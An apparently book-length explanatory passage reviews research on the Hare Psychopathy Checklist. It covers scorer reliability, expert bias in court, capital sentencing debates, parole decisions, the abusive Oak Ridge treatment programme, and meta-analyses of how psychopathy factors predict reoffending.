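The students in Fowler's experiment had only a few seconds of video and a short description of psychopathy. A PCL-R assessor usually has training, a long interview and the prisoner's records, so should do much better. Trained assessors mostly agree with each other in research, but they often disagree in court.

At Quintin Jones's 2001 sentencing hearing for murder in Texas, one expert scored him 31 on the PCL-R and called him a psychopath, while another scored him 9.5. The first score would put Jones above about 88% of the male prisoners in the checklist's comparison sample, and the second above 8 or 9%. The jury sentenced him to death. John Edens, a psychologist who studies the checklist, discussed the case in an affidavit reprinted in the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Appendix* (2021). He had not assessed Jones and took no position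 on the correct score.

### Agreement in research and in real cases

Researchers usually measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from assessors and other error)

An ICC of 1 means assessors always give the same person the same score, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised* (DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues, 2020) cites ICCs from the checklist's manual of .86 for male offenders, .88 for male forensic patients and .94 for female offenders. Most of the early studies used specially trained research assistants, whose scores had no practical consequences.

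*Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) collects studies of scores from practising professionals. The table shows some of them. Several involve civil commitment, in which an American court can detain a sex offender after his sentence ends if it considers him too dangerous to release.

| People assessed | Pairs of scores | ICC |
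|---|---|---|
| Canadian sex offenders referred for treatment | 178 | .90 |
| Swedish forensic psychiatric patients | 43 | .89 |
| Florida sex offenders considered for commitment | 69 | .84 |
| Swedish prisoners serving life sentences | 27 | .70 |
| Offenders in Canadian court cases | 102 | .59 |
| Belgian offenders found not guilty by reason of insanity | 74 | .42 |
| Texas sex offenders scored by opposing experts | 44 | .33 |

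The average across 15 studies was .70, with .83 for Canada, .67 for Europe and .65 for the United States. All the American studies involved civil commitment, so the low American figure may reflect those hearings more than the assessors. The range has not narrowed since. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a 2025 study of a Mexican prison, cites ICCs from .45 to .92 in field settings.

The manual's figures imply that scores have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Two assessors would then differ by about 3.4 points on average if the ICC were .86, and by about 5.7 points if it were .60. With a gap of 5.7 points, they could easily place the same man on opposite sides of the usual threshold of 30.

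### Why Factor 1 is harder to score

If a prisoner's file records that his parole was revoked, two assessors should give him the same score for that item. They may disagree about whether he feels remorse, because they have to infer it from what he says and does. One may interpret a flat apology as indifference, and another as embarrassment.

In a 2010 study, Edens and two colleagues compared different examiners' scores for 20 imprisoned sex offenders who had all scored at least 25. The ICC for Factor 1 was only .16. Selecting men with similar scores lowers the ICC because it leaves smaller real differences to detect, but agreement on Factor 1 remained very poor after the researchers adjusted for this.

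The gap is not always so large. In Swedish forensic psychiatry, Dåderman and Hellström (2018) found ICCs of .82 for Factor 1 and .88 for Factor 2. The Belgian study in the table found poor agreement even on Factor 2, with an ICC of .28 when both assessments took place in the same type of setting, according to Palo Alto University's *PCL-R Demonstrates Inadequate Field Reliability and Validity*. So assessors don't always score items about a person's history reliably, perhaps because they sometimes have different records or don't read them carefully enough.

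Training seems to help. In a study of 14 Texas evaluators, about 32% of the variation in total scores came from who did the scoring. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* reports that the figure was 20% or less for each factor and facet among the 11 evaluators who said they had PCL-R training.

 Only three evaluators lacked training, though, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

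Training doesn't remove the problem of unreliable Factor 1 scores. Blais, Forth and Hare studied 280 people who scored practice cases after a workshop run by Hare's organisation. Edens reports that agreement on the personality items was quite poor, and that the three researchers judged the scores too unreliable for criminal cases. But Olver and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that well-trained assessors with good information can agree.

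The checklist tends to measure lack of guilt less reliably than a history of disorderly behaviour. Random scoring errors also weaken any correlation between Factor 1, which includes lack of guilt, and later behaviour, so a weak correlation would not prove that lack of guilt is harmless.

### Experts who think they are working for one side

In 23 Texas commitment cases, the state's experts scored offenders about one standard deviation higher than the offenders' own experts (d = 1.03). In a separate review of 29 American commitment cases, prosecution experts gave scores of 30 or more in nearly half of the cases, and defence experts in fewer than a tenth. Bias could explain these gaps, but so could lawyers choosing experts who habitually score high or low. Cases in which the experts agree may also be less likely to reach a hearing.

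Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out these alternatives by assigning experts to sides at random. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on the PCL-R and the Static-99, a more structured checklist for sex offenders. Three weeks later, 108 of them returned for what they believed was paid consulting work, at $100 a file. Each spent 10 to 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to represent the prosecution or the defence. All of them then scored the same case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four guessed the job was a deception.

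In three of the four cases, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave significantly higher PCL-R scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The difference averaged about 3 points, with effect sizes between 0.55 and 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 65% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The fourth offender was very low in psychopathy, which left defence experts little room to give lower scores.

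The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert. The prosecution expert's score was more than 6 points higher in 29% of pairings. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%, but that benchmark seems too low. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √2 × 3, or about 4.2 points. The prosecution score would then be more than 6 points higher in about 8% of pairings, still far below the observed 29%.

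A short talk with a lawyer is a weaker influence than months of work on a real case, so the effect in court could be larger. The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution experts scored too high, the defence experts too low, or both.

*Adversarial allegiance* (2015) describes possible causes, including loyalty to the team, a tendency to notice evidence for one's own side, and the hope of more paid work. It also reports that only some of the experts were swayed. Most experts thought other people were the ones at risk. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

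Having courts appoint the experts may reduce the problem. Olver and colleagues describe a set of 36 Canadian cases with an ICC of .82 for the PCL-R and no sign of allegiance effects on another risk tool. The researchers who studied those cases thought courts had probably appointed many of the experts, but they did not know. A court could also average two independent scores. If one score has an ICC of .60, the average of two has an ICC of 2 × .60/(1 + .60), or .75.

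### Files, interviews and questionnaires

A prisoner can charm his interviewer, but that doesn't change the convictions already recorded in his file. Files also contain accounts from victims, teachers and former employers, who saw him when he had less reason to behave well. Files can still be misleading, since a therapist he charmed may have written a glowing report.

Olver and colleagues cite a study in which jail detainees with moderate to high Factor 1 scores were better than others at hiding antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores on several risk tools. They also cite a meta-analysis in which PCL scores based only on files were slightly more strongly associated with antisocial conduct (d = 0.60) than scores based on files and interviews (d = 0.52). This difference gives some support to relying on files, but the two groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

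An interview can still reveal things missing from the file. An assessor can hear whether a man talks glibly, ask how he felt about a victim, and see how he responds when his story contradicts the record. This may be why file-only scores tend to be slightly low for people high in psychopathy.

Interviewees can also prepare. A 1998 manual for Californian defence lawyers reprinted the PCL-R interview questions and advised lawyers to find out how a client would answer them. If the answers were damaging, the manual advised against having the test done and recommended carefully preparing the client in case a prosecution expert asked the same questions. An assessor should therefore read the file first and use the interview to check what it says.

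The experts in Murrie's study worked only from files, so no offender could have charmed them, but their scores still shifted toward the side they believed they were working for.

Scores on self-report questionnaires correlate with behaviour such as keeping a partner's money in the Greek prison experiment, although the questionnaires seem even easier to manipulate. One reason is that anonymous participants gain little by lying. Some callous people may also see nothing shameful in agreeing that they look after themselves first.

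Callousness scores can also correlate with behaviour when people answer dishonestly, as long as more callous people still tend to score higher. If everyone understated their callousness by five points, the correlation would not change. If people differed in how much they understated it, for reasons unrelated to callousness or behaviour, the correlation would shrink but not disappear. For example, if honest answers would correlate at .30 with cheating, and these differences accounted for half the variation in actual answers, the observed correlation would be .30 × √.5, or about .21.

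A questionnaire that works in anonymous research could fail as a screening test if the most callous people lie the most. That risk is serious when a job or parole depends on the answers.

### The dispute over death sentences

In 2020, DeMatteo and twelve other forensic experts, including Murrie, Boccaccini and Edens, argued that PCL-R scores "cannot and should not" be used in American capital sentencing to predict serious violence in prison. Some states require or allow juries to consider whether a defendant will be dangerous. Because the alternative to execution is usually life in prison, the experts held that the relevant danger is violence inside a high-security prison. They cited a meta-analysis in which PCL scores correlated only .17 with physical violence in institutions.

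They also argued that individual scores are too imprecise. Suppose an assessor gives a defendant 30 points and the ICC is .80, which is better than in many real cases. A second assessor's score would have a 95% chance of falling between 19 and 36. The range extends further below 30 than above it because an unusually high score is more likely to be too high than too low.

Their third concern was that the word "psychopath" prejudices juries. In an experiment that Edens describes in his affidavit, 60% of mock jurors supported execution when they read that the defendant was psychopathic, compared with 38% when they read that he had no mental disorder. The other facts were the same.

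Olver and 21 colleagues replied that the checklist was being blamed for problems caused by bad assessors and bad laws. One of them was Hare, who receives royalties from sales of the checklist. They pointed out that experts also disagree in scoring other risk tools, including the Static-99, and that those tools predict institutional violence about as well as the checklist does. In their meta-analysis, people who committed serious violence in institutions had higher PCL scores (d = 0.62), but that estimate came from only two studies with 343 people, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.16 to 1.08.

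They also objected to DeMatteo's doubts about applying group data to individuals. Insurers do this whenever they set a premium, and a probability can be useful without giving certainty. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help when two experts disagree about which group the defendant belongs to.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Olver and colleagues recommended against basing life-or-death decisions on the PCL-R alone and urged extreme caution with the label "psychopath". They still wanted assessors to be able to use the checklist alongside other evidence.

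DeMatteo and colleagues replied in *Death Is Different* (2020), dismissing much of the new data as irrelevant to capital cases. Hare, Olver and colleagues responded in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing* (2020) that the original statement had the same weakness, because its evidence on agreement came from civil commitment hearings. They added that removing one outlying study raises the Canadian average to .87, the same as in the manual.

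However, that study is the one of 102 Canadian court cases, which resemble a capital trial more closely than routine treatment assessments do, so leaving it out removes some of the most relevant evidence. Hare and colleagues are right that nobody in this exchange had measured agreement in capital cases specifically. But that lack of evidence is a reason to keep the scores out of those cases, because the prosecution is asking a jury to rely on them when deciding whether someone should die.

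## Records of parole boards and treatment programmes

A parole board has to predict how a prisoner will behave after release, often after hearing him talk about his crime and his plans. If people high in psychopathy are good at persuading boards, they should win release more often than their later conduct justifies. Canadian records show something like this, but nobody has established that persuasiveness is the reason. Therapists in treatment programmes face the same difficulty over a longer period, because a prisoner who seems to have changed may only have learned what they like to hear.

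### Release decisions in Canada and Massachusetts

Conditional release lets a prisoner serve part of his sentence in the community, under supervision and set rules. *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson, 2009) reviewed the files of 310 men serving federal sentences in Canada. Psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to succeed in their applications for conditional release, with a similar pattern among sex offenders and other offenders. The psychopathic men also had longer criminal records and a high rate of reoffending. The researchers concluded that psychopathic men are very good at persuading parole boards, and called for special training for people who deal with them.

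Porter and colleagues had expected psychopathic sex offenders to perform well at their hearings, but they worked from files rather than watching the hearings. They inferred from the release records in those files that the offenders had been persuasive.

Part of the association could come from the checklist's item on revoked conditional release, because only men who have been granted release can score points on it. A man who was released and broke the rules might therefore score 30, two points more than an otherwise identical man who was never released. If assessors scored the men after such releases, some of them counted as psychopathic partly because a board had once released them. But two points out of 40 are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

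The number of applications may matter more. Psychopathic men had committed more offences, so many of them had probably applied for release more often. Suppose a board grants 30% of applications, and charm has no effect on its decisions. A man who applies once has a 30% chance of release, but a man who applies three times has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of being released at least once, which is 2.2 times as high. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing success rates per application. But boards also consider a prisoner's conduct in custody and whether he has a home and a job to go to, among other things, and researchers can adjust for these only if the files record them.

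A better test of charm would be to give two panels the same files and let only one of them meet the prisoners. If psychopathic men win boards over in person, they should do better with the panel that meets them.

Without an experiment, researchers can still check which psychopathic traits are associated with release. Charm, lying and lack of remorse all belong to Factor 1, so if a convincing performance deceives boards, men with high Factor 1 scores should be released more often. *Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2021) examined release decisions for 207 men from a Massachusetts treatment centre for sex offenders classed as dangerous. Factor 1 scores were unrelated to the decisions. To the researchers' surprise, men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to be selected for gradual release. Among men with high Factor 2 scores, those who also had high Factor 1 scores were less likely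 to be released.

An impulsive and irresponsible past seems an odd reason to release anyone, so the link between the two may reflect the mix of offenders. *Treatment of psychopathic offenders* (Olver, 2016) reports that about a third of rapists meet the checklist's criteria for psychopathy, compared with 5% to 10% of men who sexually abuse children. If the boards were more reluctant to release child abusers, they would have released more rapists, who tend to score higher.

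The Massachusetts results are evidence against the idea that charm sways boards, but they come from an unusual setting. Boards that deal only with men classed as dangerous may expect manipulation and discount it. Assessors also score Factor 1 less reliably than Factor 2, which would make a weak link with release harder to detect. Psychopathy did not predict reoffending in this sample either, possibly because so many of the men had child victims. The boards therefore made no obvious mistake by giving Factor 1 little weight.

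The right change for a board depends on the explanation. If charm is the problem, members could decide more cases on paper, or write down a provisional decision before they meet the prisoner. If members give too little weight to criminal records, training them to spot a manipulative manner won't help much.

### How Oak Ridge ran

An offender who is putting on an act has to keep it up for much longer in treatment than at a parole hearing. In the best-known attempt to treat psychopathic offenders, the institution also gave them power over other patients.

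Oak Ridge was the maximum-security division of a psychiatric hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. Many of its patients had committed violent crimes and been found not guilty by reason of insanity. Until the 1960s the staff mainly kept them sedated and under control. In 1965 the superintendent, Barry Boyd, hired the psychiatrist Elliott Barker to set up a therapeutic community, in which patients share decisions and take responsibility for each other's recovery. The British psychiatrist Maxwell Jones had developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s. Barker combined it with the philosopher Martin Buber's ideas about dialogue, and thought violent patients would improve if they learned to communicate honestly.

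Twenty-eight former patients later sued Barker, his successor Gary Maier and the province. Morgan (2020), the trial judge in *Barker v. Barker*, describes in detail how the unit worked. It had three nurses for 150 patients, so the patients largely treated each other. Committees of patients investigated misbehaviour and recommended drugs or punishments, and staff had a say only at the last stage. Patients also decided whom to put in restraints and for how long.

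The unit called the patients who supervised others "teachers". Douglas Tate, a psychologist who directed the unit for about a year, agreed at the trial that nine times out of ten the teachers were psychopaths. He also agreed that the programmes mostly ran without professional supervision. Oak Ridge therefore relied on men with little apparent concern for others to look after patients who were psychotic, drugged or suicidal.

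The lawsuit concerned three programmes. In one, Barker and Maier tried to break down patients' psychological defences by giving them amphetamines, scopolamine, alcohol and, from 1967, LSD. Some became delirious for days, while other patients watched over them, sometimes strapped to them at the wrist. In 1975 Maier gave LSD to 26 men at once, which alarmed the attendants and helped end the drug's use.

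Another programme took place in the "Total Encounter Capsule", a soundproof, windowless room measuring 8 by 10 feet. Groups of naked men stayed there for up to 11 days with the lights always on, and drank liquid food through straws in the wall. Barker often put patients with schizophrenia in with men he considered psychopaths, hoping they would confront each other and begin to talk honestly.

The former patients all described the disciplinary programme as the worst. A man sat on a hard floor with his legs straight out for sessions of about four hours and could move only four times, with a teacher's permission. He needed 14 perfect days in a row to leave, and a lapse in posture, language or attitude could send him back to the start.

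Patients had a strong reason to go along with the programmes. Maier described them as the "principal door to freedom" and conceded that men who stayed out of them could expect to spend a decade or more in maximum security. The system rewarded patients for showing whatever change the group demanded, whether or not they had changed. This makes their praise hard to interpret. Barker reported that 90% of the men found the Capsule helpful, but men who hoped to leave had a reason not to criticise it.

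Morgan found that the doctors' approach to consent fell well below the ethical standards of the time, and that the programmes were both treatment and haphazard research. northeastNOW's *Psychiatrists, Ontario government liable for horrific patient abuse* (2020) reports that the judge held the psychiatrists and the province liable. In 2022 Ontario's Court of Appeal agreed that they had breached their fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty they owed to people in their care. According to Blaney McMurtry's *Court Of Appeal Summaries* (2022), the court overturned the finding that the doctors had committed assault and battery, and found a factual error in the judge's assessment of four patients' claims. Szigeti's *Behind locked doors* (2022) notes that damages ranged from $1,000 to nearly $3 million. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear a further appeal in *His Majesty the King in Right of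 Ontario, et al* (2023).

### What the men did after release

*Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) compared 176 men who had spent at least two years in the Oak Ridge programme with 146 untreated men, matched on age and criminal history. Most of the untreated men had gone to prison instead. The follow-up averaged more than ten years. The table shows how many reoffended, using figures from *Psychopathy, Treatment Involvement, and Subsequent Violence Among Civil Psychiatric Patients* (Skeem, Monahan and Mulvey, 2002).

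| Group | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic, treated | 87% | 77% |
| Psychopathic, untreated | 90% | 55% |
| Other offenders, treated | 44% | 22% |
| Other offenders, untreated | 58% | 39% |

Nearly all the psychopathic men reoffended with or without treatment, but 22 more per 100 reoffended violently among those who were treated than among those who were not. Among the other offenders, treated men were less likely to reoffend at all, and 17 fewer per 100 reoffended violently.

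The increase at Oak Ridge was in violence, and a better understanding of feelings would seem more useful for fraud than for assault. This is a reason to doubt the popular explanation that the programme taught psychopathic men how other people feel and that they used this knowledge to exploit them. Hare expressed a similar view in 1993, when he wrote that most therapy gives psychopaths little more than new excuses and new insights into people's weaknesses.

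The programme also gave these men drugs, harsh discipline and practice in controlling weaker patients, any of which might have made them more violent. Psychopathic patients went to the disciplinary programme and to seclusion more often than others, and men who were punished in these ways more often were more likely to reoffend. Skeem and colleagues noted in 2002 that nobody seemed to have checked whether the harmful effect remained after adjusting for punishment. That analysis would be hard to interpret, because the most violent men were probably punished the most.

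Nobody assigned the men to treatment at random, so men of the same age with similar records may still have differed in ways that led a court to send some to hospital and others to prison. It is less clear why such differences would make treatment look good for one group and bad for the other, so the contrast is worth taking seriously. But the evidence concerns a coercive programme that patients ran themselves. Rice and colleagues concluded that it was "the wrong program for serious psychopathic offenders", and Olver complains that others have often cited the study as proof that treatment in general makes psychopaths worse.

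A later study seemed to extend the finding to ordinary courses. As Skeem and colleagues describe it, Hare and three co-authors followed 278 men from seven English prisons for two years. Some had taken short courses in anger management and social skills. The effect of the courses did not depend on the men's total psychopathy scores. But among the men with high Factor 1 scores, 86% of those who had taken a course reoffended, compared with 59% of those who hadn't.

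The researchers suggested that these men had learned to exploit people better. But they found a similar pattern for education and job training, which would offer much less opportunity to learn manipulation. Some unmeasured difference between men who took courses and men who didn't could explain both results. The courses also failed to help the other prisoners, so they were a poor test of what good treatment could do.

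### Good behaviour in treatment

A parole board that can't tell whether a prisoner means what he says may look at how he behaved during months of treatment. Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, tested whether this behaviour predicts how men do on parole. They studied 283 sex offenders who had attended a prison programme in Ontario, and rated each man's behaviour in sessions, the quality of his homework, and how motivated and changed he seemed. They expected the men who behaved well to do better.

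The men who scored high on both psychopathy and treatment behaviour had the worst outcomes. Later accounts put their risk of a serious new offence at about four to five times that of the other men. The finding suggested that some dangerous men were using treatment to make a good impression. However, the researchers counted any PCL-R score of 15 or more as high, half the usual threshold, so the group must have included men whom few researchers would call psychopathic.

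The result did not hold when Barbaree (2005), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism*, checked the same men against a national police database. By then, 34% of the high scorers who had behaved well in treatment had reoffended violently, compared with 30% of those who had behaved badly. Treatment behaviour no longer predicted reoffending, either alone or in combination with psychopathy. The average follow-up had grown from 32 to 62 months, but further analysis ruled out the longer follow-up as the reason for the change. The first set of records had been incomplete, and the fuller data reduced the differences between the groups.

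Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, enlarged the sample to 418 men and used a stricter psychopathy threshold of 25. Contrary to the earlier result, men above the threshold who had responded badly to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner. Olver takes this as a sign that the programme reduced reoffending among psychopathic men who did well in it.

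That conclusion is too strong. The difference was no longer significant when Langton and colleagues excluded the men who had dropped out of treatment, and the study had no untreated group. The pattern also did not appear for serious offences in general. Across the whole sample, ratings of how well men had responded to treatment predicted neither sexual nor other serious reoffending. Boards therefore have little reason to treat good behaviour in therapy as a warning sign in a psychopathic man, or as reassurance in any man.

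Most of the evidence doesn't support the picture of psychopathic men as model patients who fool their therapists. *Treating Criminal Psychopaths in a Therapeutic Community Program* (Ogloff, Wong and Greenwood, 1990) studied 80 men in a professionally supervised therapeutic community in Saskatoon. Psychopathic men seemed less motivated and seemed to improve less than the others, and they stayed for an average of 104 days, compared with 242 for men with low psychopathy scores. Olver describes similar results from later programmes in the same city. Men with high scores on the affective facet reported weaker emotional bonds with their therapists and showed the least change.

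Staff rated psychopathic patients as less improved than other patients, which suggests that they were not generally good at faking progress. But averages can hide a few skilful exceptions. Olver describes likeable patients who win special favours and turn members of staff against each other. One therapist becomes the patient's advocate, while colleagues who have seen more of his conduct want him removed. A parole board that hears only from the advocate will get a misleading report, even though the treatment team as a whole had enough information to correct it.

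### Programmes that aim at conduct

If therapists can't reliably tell remorse from a good imitation, they can stop making remorse the goal. Stephen Wong, a Canadian psychologist, has proposed a model of treatment in which therapists manage the Factor 1 traits as an obstacle and focus on the problems behind a man's offending, such as drinking, a quick temper, criminal friends or the belief that his victims deserved it.

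Suppose a man tends to attack people when he is drunk and feels insulted. A therapist could help him drink less, avoid the bar where most of his fights start, and practise walking away. None of this requires him to feel sorry for the people he has hurt, but he has to want to stay out of prison and be able to act on that when someone provokes him.

The model also includes guidance on how staff can protect themselves from manipulation. They should agree on rules, talk openly with each other about the patient and write down every contact with him. A patient can still charm one therapist, but colleagues can compare what he tells that therapist with what he told them last week.

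These programmes are also far less intensive than Oak Ridge, where treatment took about 80 hours a week. Even a high-intensity modern programme usually involves 10 to 15 hours a week for eight or nine months, or about 450 to 500 hours in all, which an Oak Ridge patient would have reached in about six weeks.

Olver reviews several evaluations from Canadian federal prisons, some of which he helped to conduct. One followed 156 sex offenders from a Saskatoon programme for an average of ten years. Of the psychopathic men who started treatment, 73% finished it. Those who finished had a rate of violent reoffending a third lower than those who dropped out. Men who stay in treatment may be less impulsive to begin with, so they might have reoffended less than the dropouts even without it.

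The same evaluation used a more informative measure, the change in each man's score on a list of treatable risk factors from before treatment to after. Among the psychopathic men, greater improvement was associated with less violent reoffending (r = −.40). In a separate programme for 152 violent offenders with an average PCL-R score of 26, each point of improvement on a similar scale was associated with about a 10% lower risk of a new violent offence at any given time. A five-point improvement would correspond to a risk about 41% lower (1 − 0.9⁵).

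Those results suggest that specific changes in attitudes and behaviour are a better guide than a therapist's overall impression. A smaller study of high-risk sex offenders in Kingston, Ontario, found a similar pattern. Ratings of "good progress" were unrelated to reoffending among the psychopathic men. But of the 20 whom assessors judged to have lowered their risk, 30% reoffended violently, compared with 50% of the 22 who had not. With groups this small, the 20-point gap could easily have arisen by chance (95% confidence interval about −9 to 49 points).

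Improvement scores cannot show that treatment caused the improvement, since some men may have decided to change before they arrived. Wong and colleagues came closer by matching 32 psychopathic men who had completed the violence programme with 32 untreated psychopathic men. The groups were about equally likely to be reconvicted, and did not differ in how soon or how many times. But the treated men received a little over half as much prison time for their new offences, which suggests that those offences were less serious. Prison time was the only one of the four outcomes to show a clear benefit, and the study was small.

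### Whether psychopathy is untreatable

Cleckley wrote in 1941 that no available psychotherapy could be relied on to change a psychopath fundamentally, and some researchers still thought so in the 2000s. In 2002 the psychologist Randall Salekin challenged this view with a review of 42 treatment studies, in which about 62% of patients benefited on average. In the same review, therapeutic communities had a success rate of only 25%, close to the 20% for people who received no treatment.

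The 62% estimate is unreliable. Some of the studies described a single patient, most had no comparison group, and many used loose definitions of psychopathy. The researchers counted different things as success, from fewer convictions to more anxiety or a greater capacity for guilt. A patient who wants to please his therapist can easily report more guilt.

Later reviews are more cautious, but most still reject the idea that nothing works. Abracen, Looman and Langton (2008), in *Treatment of Sexual Offenders with Psychopathic Traits*, concluded that at least some psychopathic men reoffend less after suitable treatment, and that the most effective programmes are intensive and last many months. Skeem and colleagues studied 871 psychiatric patients, classing 72 as psychopathic and another 195 as potentially psychopathic. Psychopathic patients seemed as likely as others to become less violent after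 enough ordinary outpatient treatment. The researchers adjusted for differences in who received treatment but could not assign it at random.

None of the adult studies described here was a randomised trial, so it remains uncertain how much treatment reduces violence in psychopathic people. It is even less clear that treatment can give them a conscience. Olver thinks trying to do so will probably fail, because the emotional traits stay fairly stable through life and there is little evidence that targeting them reduces violence. Similarly, in parenting trials with callous children, the children's conduct improved much more than their empathy.

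"Untreatable" is therefore too strong if it means that treatment cannot change what psychopathic people do, though it may still be roughly right about what they feel. A clinician who believes the word may refuse a man treatment or give up on him at the first sign of trouble. Psychopathic offenders already drop out of treatment more often than others, and most will eventually leave prison, whether or not anyone has tried to treat them.

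## Follow-up studies of reoffending: why past behaviour predicts better than missing emotion

Researchers can check police and court records to see which released prisoners reoffend. These follow-ups test trust more directly than a therapist's impression does, because they record what people did after release. People with high PCL-R scores reoffend more often than others. But Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial side of the checklist, predicts reoffending better than Factor 1, which includes lack of remorse.

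### The overall link

Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo made the broadest estimate in *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, pooling 17 results from ten meta-analyses covering about 77,000 people. They found a correlation of .28 between psychopathy and dangerousness (95% confidence interval .23 to .34). If both follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathy would also be above average in dangerousness, compared with 50 if there were no link.

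"Dangerousness" here includes reoffending, breaking prison rules, aggression in laboratory tests and self-reported aggression. Its correlation with psychopathy was .34 when people rated their own psychopathy and .21 when clinicians rated it. Some self-report studies asked the same people about both their personality and their aggression, which may have inflated the correlation. But clinicians mostly rate people in prisons and secure hospitals, many of whom already have a history of violence or mental illness, so psychopathy may distinguish less between them. Gillespie and colleagues considered the evidence convincing for general and violent reoffending, but weaker for sexual reoffending.

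*Psychopathy and recidivism* (Hemphill, Hare and Wong, 1998) looked only at reoffending. PCL-R scores correlated at .27 with any reoffending, .27 with violent reoffending and .23 with sexual reoffending. One year after release, psychopathic offenders were about three times as likely as other offenders to have reoffended, and about four times as likely to have done so violently. Even with a threefold difference, a prediction that a psychopathic offender will reoffend within a year could often be wrong. If 15% of other offenders reoffended in that time, about 45% of psychopathic offenders would, and about 55% would not.

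Later comparisons did not support another conclusion by Hemphill and colleagues, that the PCL-R predicted violence better than scales designed for the purpose. *The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) compared nine tools, using 28 reports that had each tested more than one of them, and found all nine about equally accurate. *Psychopathic Personality* (Skeem and colleagues, 2011) describes another comparison of nine tools, with 25,980 participants, in which the PCL-R was the least accurate. A board that wants only a forecast could therefore use a cheaper tool that doesn't require anyone to judge a prisoner's remorse.

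### What each factor predicts

Researchers often report the difference between reoffenders and others as *d*, the gap between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations. A more intuitive measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of .5 is no better than guessing. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the conversion is

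AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

Leistico, Salekin and colleagues (2007), in *A Large-Scale Meta-Analysis Relating the Hare Measures of Psychopathy to Antisocial Conduct*, combined 95 studies with 15,826 participants. They compared people who reoffended or broke institutional rules with people who did neither. The difference was 0.60 for Factor 2 and 0.38 for Factor 1, which gives:

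- Factor 2: Φ(0.60/1.414) = Φ(0.42) = .66
- Factor 1: Φ(0.38/1.414) = Φ(0.27) = .61

So Factor 2 would rank a random pair correctly about 66 times in 100, and Factor 1 about 61 times. The difference is real but modest, and on these figures Factor 1 is clearly better than guessing.

Factor 1 is a weaker predictor when assessors score people before anyone knows how they will behave. In these studies, the effect size was 0.29 for Factor 1 (an AUC of .58) and 0.53 for Factor 2 (.65). In studies where assessors may have known the outcome, it was 0.45 for Factor 1 and 0.55 for Factor 2. An assessor who knows that a man went on to rob someone may find his earlier apology less convincing, but this knowledge shouldn't affect how the assessor scores his childhood behaviour problems. The difference for Factor 1 persisted after Leistico and colleagues adjusted for the type of institution and for whether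 assessors had used interviews.

Factor 1 also has little connection with sexual reoffending. *Psychopathy and the combination of psychopathy and sexual deviance* (Hawes, Boccaccini and Murrie, 2013) combined 20 studies with 5,239 participants. Factor 2 had an effect of 0.44 and its antisocial facet 0.40, while Factor 1 and all the other facets had effects between 0.01 and 0.17. The table compares these results with the others, and its figures for the 1998 review are conversions by Leistico and colleagues.

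| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Factor 1 (*d*) | Factor 2 (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemphill and colleagues | Any reoffending | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Hemphill and colleagues | Violent reoffending | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Leistico and colleagues | Any reoffending | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Leistico and colleagues, people scored first | Reoffending or breaking institutional rules | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Hawes and colleagues | Sexual reoffending | 0.17 or less | 0.44 |

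Hemphill and colleagues reported that the two factors contributed equally to predicting violence, which is the main exception to the pattern. But the converted figures show a larger effect for Factor 2, and they come from only six studies, too few to establish that the factors predict violence equally well. Leistico and colleagues list six earlier meta-analyses that compared the factors, including Hemphill's. Factor 2 had the larger effect in all 17 comparisons, although many of the same studies appear in more than one meta-analysis.

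Estimates of how well Factor 1 predicts violence vary. Yang and colleagues found that it did no better than chance among men, while Leistico and colleagues found an effect of 0.40 for violent offences. The second figure may be too high because it includes studies whose assessors could have known the outcome. Leistico and colleagues also found that Factor 1 was more closely related to misconduct in samples with more women, so a result from men may not apply to everyone.

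Some clinicians consider psychopathy especially dangerous when combined with deviant sexual interests. In six studies reviewed by Hawes and colleagues, offenders high on both had about three times the odds of reoffending sexually. However, Harris, Boccaccini and Rice point out in *Field Measures of Psychopathy and Sexual Deviance as Predictors of Recidivism* that the supporting studies measured sexual deviance in ways clinicians rarely use in practice.

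### Predicting crime from crime

One explanation for Factor 2's advantage is that it partly measures past crime, so it may predict a man's next offence without revealing anything about his personality.

Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007), in *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, argued that the checklist confuses personality disorder with criminal behaviour. Their example was a British programme for dangerous people with severe personality disorders, which used the PCL-R to select participants and required a link between a person's disorder and his risk of future crime. If the measure of the disorder already includes past crime, we should expect it to be linked to future crime.

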